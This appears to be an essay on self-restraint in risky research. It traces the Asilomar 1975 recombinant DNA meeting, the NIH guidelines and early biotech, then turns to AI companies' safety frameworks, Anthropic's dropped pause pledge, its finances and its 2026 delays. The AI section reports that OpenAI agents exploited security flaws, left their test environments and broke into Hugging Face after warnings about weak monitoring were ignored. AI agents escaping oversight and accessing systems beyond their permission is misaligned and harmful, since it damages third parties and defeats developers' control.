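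Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, wanted stricter rules than the rest of his working group, unlike the best-known dissenters, who thought the rules were too strict. The others in his group considered existing safety rules for tumor viruses sufficient for most experiments. Lewis wrote a minority report on his own, arguing that scientists should not put animal virus DNA into bacteria until they had safer carriers. A day later the whole group endorsed biological as well as physical containment, and the meeting's final statement came close to Lewis's position.

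### The lawyers

The legal session on Wednesday evening was partly meant to frighten the scientists. Capron told the Science History Institute that Singer and her husband Daniel, a lawyer who had organized the panel, had taken him aside and asked him to shake things up.

Capron told the audience that they were not competent to decide how much risk the public should bear in return for the benefits. Freedom of thought, he said, did not include the freedom to injure people. Roger Dworkin, another law professor, explained that an injured person could sue the scientist and the university for millions of dollars. A jury, whose members were "experts in nothing," would help decide the case. He added that federal law required employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards, and that the secretary of labor might set the rules for the scientists' research.

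The organizers spent the night writing a statement, which they handed out on Thursday morning. The participants had to leave the conference center at noon. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner asked for a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed that it should. The participants argued over the details until the lunch bell rang. Berg then asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, and four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording.

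The organizers revised the text after the vote, which annoyed some participants. Grace also reports a later complaint, based on the recollections of Cohen and Boyer, that the atmosphere had made people afraid to vote as they wished. Cohen and two Nobel laureates voted no, so open dissent was possible. It may have been harder for a scientist without a reputation. The day after the meeting, a new NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in 1976.

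### Matching containment to risk

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. They defined four levels:

| Level | Type of experiment | Main physical precautions | Bacteria and carriers of DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
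| Low | Creates a new organism that is unlikely to be more harmful than the original | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Might create an organism that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, more use of safety cabinets, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
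| High | Could cause severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste | Rigorously tested and able to grow only in the laboratory |

Physical and biological containment multiply each other's effect. For example, if one bacterium in a million escaped from a laboratory and one in a million could survive outside, only one in a trillion would do both, assuming the two chances were independent. The organizers expected weakened organisms to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude," but warned that scientists had to test them first. Grace notes that the weakened *E. coli* later proved hardier than its designers believed.

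Suppose a biologist wants to cut up all of a monkey's DNA and copy random pieces in *E. coli*. Monkey DNA may contain hidden viruses that can infect people, and the biologist does not know what is in each piece. The statement therefore assigns the experiment to a moderate-risk laboratory and requires bacteria and carriers that have been shown to grow poorly outside it. The pieces must stay at that level until the biologist has fully characterized them. A purified piece with a known, harmless function can move to a low-risk laboratory. The same experiment with frog DNA could start in a low-risk laboratory, using the safest bacteria and carriers available.

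The biologist could not have started the monkey experiment the day after the Asilomar meeting, because suitable weakened bacteria did not exist yet. In July 1974, the Berg letter had only asked scientists to think carefully before doing it. So although the meeting officially ended the halt, it tightened the rules for some experiments. One participant complained that this was a moratorium with no end in sight, since nobody had said who would decide when a carrier was safe.

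The statement also ruled out three kinds of experiment for the time being: copying DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 liters of culture with recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

### Why the halt held

Matthew Cobb, a zoologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, told the Science History Institute that the organizers could call a halt because "basically they knew everybody." Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public that the "very tiny number of people" in the field made it possible to keep things under control.

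A small field was not enough by itself to secure compliance, however. In 1971 Lewis was reluctant to share some hybrid viruses containing SV40 genes unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. Watson confronted him and listed ways to force him to hand them over. The NIH later required outside researchers to sign an agreement before receiving such viruses, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them broke it. These scientists belonged to much the same community that observed the Berg letter without signing anything.

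Publicity may explain the difference. A scientist who mishandled a virus in a private laboratory could expect nobody to notice, but one who did a type 2 experiment in 1974 would have gained little without publishing it, which would have revealed the breach to colleagues and the press. This is a guess, but it fits Grace's view that scientists complied mainly because of informal pressure.

The scientists also shared funders. The NIH paid for much of the research in the United States and some of it in Europe, and scientists judged one another's grant applications. A researcher who ignored the 1974 halt would still have needed colleagues to approve their next grant, although nobody made the halt a condition of funding.

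Money was already a temptation, though a smaller one than it later became. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt. Berg learned of the application a few weeks before Asilomar. Cobb says that Berg was furious and that the meeting might have collapsed if a journalist had found out. But the patent rested on work already done, and there were no products yet whose sales depended on breaking the halt. Boyer did not help found the biotechnology company Genentech until 1976.

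Above all, the halt was short. The signers promised a meeting within months, and scientists who waited did not expect to lose a discovery to their rivals, who were waiting too. Joliot had no such assurance in 1939. The excited calls from the payphone suggest that many scientists would not have waited much longer. The episode is good evidence that a small community can hold itself to a brief, limited pause, but it provides almost no evidence about a long pause.

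Grace asks what would have happened if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and the new rules halve the chance of an escape. The rules would prevent half the harm from an organism that causes stomachaches, but if the organism could destroy civilization, they would only delay the disaster by about a month. She thinks the scientists could have moved experiments into stricter categories if the risks had looked somewhat worse, but she is unsure whether they would have shut down most of their own field.

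The feared organisms never appeared. An editorial, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, calls the concerns "greatly overstated," and Cohen says that he and the other signers raised alarms "coming out of thin air." These criticisms rely partly on hindsight. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence at Asilomar that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to spread plasmids in the gut, but nobody had much data on the new hybrids. A short pause of seven months to think about them was reasonable.

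### What the experts left out

At the start of the meeting, Baltimore excluded medical uses, commercial uses and biological weapons from the discussion. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted in GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting focused on safety, "on the means, not the ends." Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists that included Beckwith, sent an open letter asking the participants to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

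The narrow agenda seems to have affected the later debate. Shortly before the meeting, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg about the moral and political implications of genetic engineering. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, American debate over the next two years moved away from such questions, which had been central at the start of the decade, toward laboratory safety, regulation and who should decide.

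In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the Asilomar model contains controversy by keeping the public out, and that AI companies and researchers repeated the pattern when they adopted the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Blue and Hogan draw on Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, two scholars of science and politics who object to the idea that scientists should decide which dangers are worth discussing, with the public and its laws catching up afterward.

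Berg replied that the choice was deliberate. He said there was too little time and that applications such as altering human genes were too speculative, while the risk to public health was immediate. He and Baltimore told Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because it kept to scientific questions. Cobb, who is critical of the meeting in other ways, doubts that the scientists would have said anything sensible about ethics.

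Berg's defense is reasonable for human genetic engineering, which was many years away. It is weaker for weapons, since anyone able to make a harmful bacterium by accident might also make one on purpose. One working group warned of military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them. Many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had settled the matter, but the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was secretly expanding its weapons program. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons and could have explained the threat.

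The defense also leaves Capron's objection unanswered. Biologists could estimate how likely a bacterium was to escape, but how much risk their neighbors should accept was not a scientific question. The people who decided it were those who most wanted to resume the experiments. The community's small size and close ties made the halt possible, but they also made it easy to leave everyone else out of the decision.

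### The 2025 anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries met at Asilomar to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organizers invited artists, social scientists, Indigenous organizations and many young researchers, and this time the agenda included biological weapons. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports on an open statement that nevertheless challenged the meeting's right to make policy proposals.

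Over the next three months, groups of participants wrote 27 "entreaties," or requests for action, rather than a joint statement. Each entreaty needed the support of only 10 percent of those attending. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes several of them. One condemns biological weapons, another proposes ways to assess organisms before their release into the environment, and a third suggests restricting access to biological AI models according to their risk.

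Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts these requests with the earlier statement. In 1975 scientists promised to restrain their own work, and the NIH could turn that promise into rules. The people who made the later requests mostly asked others to act, so they gave regulators no promise to enforce.

A promise would have achieved less in 2025 because the participants no longer controlled the technology. Imperiale finds it hard to imagine repeating the original meeting now that the tools are cheap and widespread. Participants at the anniversary discussed the example of Evo 2, an AI model that can write genetic sequences. Its developers had left the genomes of known human viruses out of its training data as a precaution. Within a month of the model's publication, a user had restored the data and posted the altered model online.

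## The research rules after Asilomar and the arrival of biotechnology companies

The scientists at Asilomar could only recommend precautions, but the NIH could enforce them because it paid for much of the research. It spent sixteen months turning the meeting's statement into detailed guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued on June 23, 1976. Relying on grants for enforcement suited a field in which nearly everyone needed them, but Genentech had been founded that April with private money and did not need a grant.

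### Grants as a means of enforcement

Like the Asilomar statement, the guidelines banned some experiments and matched containment to risk for the rest. They numbered the four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4, the strictest. NIH (1976) said in its press release that the Asilomar statement would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which first met the day after Asilomar, recommended a containment level for each kind of experiment, and the director made the decision. Most of its early members were scientists. At the end of 1978 it gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists.

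Each institution also needed its own biosafety committee. According to a 1981 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, at least a fifth of a committee's members had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community. Members could not review projects they were involved in or had a financial interest in. Under the 1976 rules, both the local committee and an NIH office had to review every permitted experiment before it began.

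The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of NIH funding, which could be cut off for the offending project or for every project at the institution. This gave universities a strong reason to watch their own scientists. Fredrickson also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures, much as Breit had relied on editors in 1940.

The NIH did punish people, including Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 he put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without authorization. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's 1997 paper for a presidential bioethics commission, reports that Cline lost several grants and resigned as head of his department. For three years he had to show the investigators' report to anyone reviewing his applications for NIH money.

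Expert review could also catch mistakes. One application to the advisory committee failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve poison.

Johnson (1982) notes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that the 1976 guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon required the same precautions of the scientists they funded, but companies spending their own money were not bound by them. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new law.

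### The Cambridge dispute

A city could regulate research no matter who paid for it. In the summer of 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called the city council together to stop recombinant DNA work at Harvard. Time quoted his warning that something "could crawl out of the laboratory." At the council's request, Harvard and MIT suspended P3 work while a board of eight citizens studied the matter. In February 1977 the council overrode Vellucci and let the work resume under an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH's rules.

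Science for the People had asked the Asilomar scientists to wait for this kind of public review. The Cambridge review delayed P3 work there for about seven months, and the citizens reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts. That is some evidence against the common fear among biologists that the public would shut their field down. But other cities could have reached different conclusions, and scientists dreaded having to follow different rules in every town.

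### Why Congress passed no law

Cook-Deegan writes that in March 1977 people in Washington assumed there would be a federal law and argued only about its contents. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over a few years. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a commission to license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that scientists could face fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for the House health subcommittee, described a milder House bill as a two-year measure to extend the NIH's safety requirements to privately funded work.

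Some of the scientists who had first warned of the risks now worked against Kennedy's bill. The journalist Walter Sullivan wrote that new findings had convinced them the research could be done in complete safety. They also worried that a federal law would leave states and cities free to add stricter limits.

Harvard therefore lobbied for a clause that would override local rules. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*, the university withdrew its support from a bill by Representative Paul Rogers after an amendment softened the language on federal standards. Harley Staggers, who chaired the full committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. The student newspaper also reported that some professors who thought the public had a right to check their research kept quiet while the university lobbied.

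Kennedy's bill and a House bill both got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A much weaker proposal in 1980, which would only have required companies and others outside the NIH's rules to report their work to the government, also failed. The main reasons were probably the dispute over local rules and opposition from respected scientists. Congress also had less reason to act as fear of the research faded and most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily.

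### The uncertified plasmid

While Congress was debating, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules. In January 1977 the advisory committee approved pBR322, a new plasmid made at the university, but under the rules nobody could use it until the NIH director certified it. Axel Ullrich, who had arrived from Germany six months earlier, heard about the approval through a chain of telephone calls and apparently took it for permission. He used the plasmid to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria.

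On February 4 Ullrich's laboratory discussed the plasmid's lack of certification. The group kept working with the bacteria into March. Ullrich destroyed them on March 19, after his department chairman had talked to the NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the experiment with a different plasmid, which was certified on April 18. On May 23 the laboratory's leaders announced their success at a press conference but did not mention the earlier attempt.

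A reporter for *Science* revealed it in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were surprised at how fast the San Francisco group had worked, since a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. Some later suspected that the group had not done the published experiment as described, because it had finished only three weeks after the NIH certified the second plasmid. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case questioned what the investigators had found, but the university appealed, and several facts were still in dispute when Cook-Deegan wrote.

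The breach endangered nobody. The forbidden plasmid was safer than the permitted one and was certified by the NIH that July. The breach does suggest that enforcement was weak. The NIH office in charge admitted it was "desperately understaffed," and the public learned of the breach from a journalist. Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations of the guidelines and concludes that scientists mostly respected them. But he could count only the cases that came to light, and a writer who spent 95 days in Boyer's laboratory during this period thought it "almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

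### The race to make human insulin

In the 1970s, people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of cattle and pigs. Bacteria that made human insulin would be an obvious first product, and three groups were trying to create them: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, Howard Goodman and William Rutter's in San Francisco, and Boyer's at Genentech.

The two university groups wanted to copy the natural gene. They could extract messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions, from insulin-producing cells, copy it into DNA, and insert the copies into bacteria. As with the monkey DNA discussed at Asilomar, they might also copy a hidden virus. The rules were strictest for human cells, whose viruses can already infect people. Copying the human insulin gene this way required a P4 laboratory, and the United States had very few.

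Goodman and Rutter's group, bound by the NIH's rules, started with the rat gene. Gilbert's group had to follow the same rules and also deal with the Cambridge dispute. It eventually took its work to a P4 laboratory in Britain, where it managed to copy only rat genes.

Genentech had $100,000 from venture capitalists and no federal grants to lose, but it did its early insulin work in Boyer's laboratory, at a university that had many such grants. Boyer had seen the rules derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from chemicals.

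This was possible because scientists already knew the order of the amino acids in insulin's two short chains. Riggs and Itakura could work backward from each chain to a DNA sequence that coded for it, and assemble that sequence piece by piece. DNA made this way could not contain a hidden virus, so the NIH's strictest requirements did not apply. They first tried the method on somatostatin, a hormone of only 14 amino acids, and announced in December 1977 that it had worked. In September 1978 Genentech announced that its bacteria had made human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract to develop it. American regulators approved the drug in 1982.

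Genentech won mainly because of its method, which the rules hardly restricted, rather than because the rules did not apply to private companies. The chemists who carried out the method worked at a nonprofit hospital, and Gilbert or Goodman could have chosen it too. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) argues that the image of a race hides the groups' different goals. A synthetic gene is enough to make insulin for sale, but biologists need the natural gene to learn how it is built and controlled.

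The rules therefore slowed the scientists who most wanted to understand the gene and led the company to choose a safer method. Riggs later said that the controversy over recombinant DNA had changed the plan. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* argues that without Asilomar a different group might have won. That seems likely, given how much time Gilbert's group lost.

### Voluntary rules for companies

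To bring companies under its guidelines, the NIH added a voluntary scheme. A company could set up its own biosafety committee and register its projects with the NIH, as a university did. Companies feared that rivals would use freedom of information law to read the documents they submitted, so the NIH agreed to check documents before accepting them and return any that it would have to release. The advisory committee, which normally met in public, discussed companies' applications in private.

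LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, recalls in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that both Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans. The companies particularly wanted approval for large cultures, because nobody could manufacture a drug in 10-liter batches and the guidelines prohibited larger ones unless the NIH was satisfied that the DNA was well understood and harmless. In September 1980 the committee stopped asking applicants for details of their containment equipment and required only that they name the containment level.

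The NIH could not punish a company that had no NIH grants, but companies had other reasons to cooperate. Congress might still pass a law, and in December 1978 the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug can go on sale, announced that it planned its own regulations. Some of the caution came before these threats. Irving Johnson, who ran research at Eli Lilly, wrote that his organization had halted its own work until after Asilomar.

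Patent licenses were another possible means of control. In 1976 Stanley Cohen said that Stanford University would require companies that licensed his and Boyer's patent to follow the NIH's rules. Since almost everyone who joined DNA used their methods, this could have given Stanford power over companies that the NIH lacked. But Stanford did not receive the patent until December 1980, and the first companies took licenses the following year, when the rules were already disappearing. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, had conceded in 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' own restraint.

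By 1980 a great deal of money was at stake. In June the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent living things made in the laboratory. In October Genentech sold a million shares to the public at $35 each, and the price reached $88 within an hour, although the company had no product on the market. Congress also passed the Bayh-Dole Act that year, which encouraged universities to patent discoveries made with federal money.

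### Evidence or money?

The NIH had begun to loosen its rules two years before Genentech's share sale, and the pace then quickened:

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for many experiments; most no longer need NIH review before they start |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of studies |
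| November 1980 | No federal registration or review for about 97 percent of permitted experiments |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 becomes exempt |
| April 1982 | Further simplification, but the rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The usual explanation is that scientists learned the danger was small. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, experts concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. That same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium carrying a natural animal gene usually could not make that gene's protein. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) point to millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. They praise the guidelines for starting out strict and relaxing as knowledge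 grew.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* gives more weight to money. According to the paper, deregulation and private ownership gained political support together from the mid-1970s, and the hope of commercial rewards helped relax the rules.

The evidence explains the first changes better than financial interest does. Many scientists had lost their fear by 1977, when there were few biotechnology companies to own shares in. The strict rules on human DNA had also held back Genentech, the leading company, less than its rivals, so it had little to gain from lifting them. Academic scientists had a strong but not mainly financial interest in looser rules. A source in the Crimson's report described Harvard's biologists as "passionately anxious" to get on with their research.

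Evidence about the safety of K-12 explains some of the later changes less well. If K-12 is harmless, a laboratory that uses it needs fewer precautions, but that does not explain why a company planning to grow thousands of liters of bacteria should no longer have to describe its equipment. The most likely reason is that the paperwork was a nuisance and the companies disliked revealing their methods.

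Commercial and scientific pressure sometimes failed. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had opened the Asilomar meeting, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing all penalties. The advisory committee eventually voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory. In June 1982 the committee decided not to prohibit using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 convention already banned this.

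### Berg's later doubts

Berg came to think that the conditions behind Asilomar's success would be hard to repeat. He said that the scientists of 1975 had reached agreement before an organized opposition could form, and that later controversies involved economic interests and clashes of values. He expected a similar meeting on a modern controversy to end in "acrimony and policy stagnation." He thought that only politics, where the majority decides, could produce a compromise.

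Berg helped found a biotechnology company, DNAX, in 1980. He and Singer had already warned that close ties between universities and industry made it harder to maintain the openness and trust that basic research depends on. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* quotes another participant in the 1975 meeting, who thinks that a group dominated by scientists is now too self-interested to settle the wider ethical questions. Quartz applies Berg's argument to AI, where most of the scientists work for private companies.

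Berg's pessimism fits disputes about values better than disputes about safety. Eli Lilly and Genentech had plenty of economic self-interest, but they submitted their plans to a committee that could not punish them. However, the committee was relaxing its demands during those years. It never asked either company to give up a product, so we don't know whether they would have agreed to do so.

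## AI companies holding themselves back while they compete

Eli Lilly and Genentech submitted their plans to a committee they did not run, but since 2023 the leading AI companies have mostly written their own safety rules. Some have promised to stop work that becomes too dangerous. Each company's leaders decide whether to keep such a promise, so they are a small controlling community for that company's models. They do not control the technology as a whole, because their rivals can continue the work if they stop.

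### Who can stop a model

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests its AI models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff specialists report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, and other employees look for weaknesses in the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then judge whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, learn of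 the decision afterward. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway.

Two people can therefore normally stop a model at Anthropic, compared with the dozen or two who could probably have stopped the Trinity test. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company has promised not to use contracts to keep them from raising safety concerns in public, which Szilard was not free to do. But the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them, so the company can change a promise that becomes inconvenient.

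### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched precautions to estimated danger, as the containment levels at Asilomar had. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to protect it better against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

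Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the promise's second version, of October 2024, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund note that many people still thought the promise was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

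The policy did change the company's behavior. To meet the third safety level, Anthropic built programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put that level into force in May 2025. The same month, according to Anthropic (2026), it amended the level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, a group that would include Klaus Fuchs.

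In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- **Evidence:** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- **Politics:** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models reached a threshold. The American government had instead put competitiveness first.
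- **Cost:** The highest safety levels might need protection against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND considers impossible at present.

The policy itself gives the most disputed reason. Anthropic wrote that if one company stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME more bluntly that there was no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

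This is the unilateralist's curse from the viewpoint of the company that holds back. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but every rival can use it too, and Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The lack of clear evidence seems at least as serious a problem. Bethe could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, but a company that has promised to stop at a threshold and cannot tell whether it has reached it will have to decide while its revenue depends on the answer. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

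Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that can make roughly two years of AI progress in one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all its rivals with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither promise applies when it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

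Some outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have honored. They value the new risk reports, which cover some models the public cannot use, but still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the reports.

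They are probably right that the old promise would have failed under pressure. But outsiders at least knew from it what to expect, and breaking it would have been embarrassing. A company that is free to pause but hasn't promised to can go ahead without breaking its word.

Anthropic used that freedom in the spring of 2026, when it gave only a limited release to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Limiting a release makes misuse by strangers less likely, but it does not protect against a model that causes harm while its own developers are running it, as happened at OpenAI that summer.

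### Warnings at OpenAI

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

A month later the New York Times reported that two employees had also warned top executives by email, months before the attack (carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

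In 1942 Teller's worry had to pass through Oppenheimer to reach Compton. At OpenAI the warning went directly to top executives, who had the power to act on it. But they were weighing a gap in monitoring against a release date, so they had much less reason to act than Compton, who believed he might be risking the whole human race.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying that the company took every safety report seriously but needed to improve faster, and that it had slowed some of its development. According to the summary, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

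OpenAI did stop after harm had occurred. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced model and announced that it would not release another, GPT-6.1 Astra. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Altman also postponed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions." Competition seems to have raised the amount of evidence executives wanted before stopping, in this case an attack on another company, but it did not make stopping impossible.

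### What stopping would cost

Genentech set out to make insulin with $100,000 and no products to protect. Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish before selling shares, show how much more an AI company now has at stake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports these figures for July to September 2026:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier |
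| Operating loss | $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the previous quarter |
| Net loss | $23.3 billion |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | $146.6 billion |
| Commitments to future spending | $895.4 billion |

Most of the net loss is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that holders can convert into shares, so the loss looks worse than it is. The operating loss came mainly from renting computing power at short notice, which costs much more than renting it under a long contract.

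The long contracts create a different pressure by making a pause expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about half of the $895.4 billion falls due by 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Contracts worth $213.8 billion either allow Anthropic to withdraw or depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves more than $680 billion without such terms. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for computing power even if it does not use it. A biologist who stopped work in 1974 lost some time, but Anthropic would still have to pay for many of its computers if it stopped training for a year.

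Anthropic has $69.8 billion coming due in the year after September 2026. That is slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter level, so the company is counting on growth. Price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests that cheaper rivals may be the reason.

Anthropic might still be able to afford a short pause. Its cash and credit would cover the $69.8 billion twice, and customers would keep paying for its existing models. A pause long enough for rivals to release clearly better models would be much harder to afford.

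### The steps of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several restraints. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes them:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.
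- It paused general release of new frontier models.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.
- It gave embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners, access to its models and processes much like an employee's.

The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve the new model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

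The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, tried to estimate how much the steps would delay it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. If the company kept up the 14-day wait, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty.

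Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was counting what Anthropic loses by delaying and Lifland was counting how much later the danger arrives. If both are right, a company acting alone gives up a large part of its lead to gain the world a few days, which is discouraging. But postponing dangerous capabilities was not the main purpose of the delay. If thieves would otherwise have stolen the new model's weights, six weeks of security work could be far more valuable than a three-day postponement.

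The embedded evaluators address one of Ord's complaints about the Manhattan Project, that nobody outside it checked the physicists' work before the test. Their access may resemble what METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had in an earlier review, when it examined a trial version of Anthropic's risk report in 2025. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. An evaluator with similar access at OpenAI might have discovered the two employees' emails.

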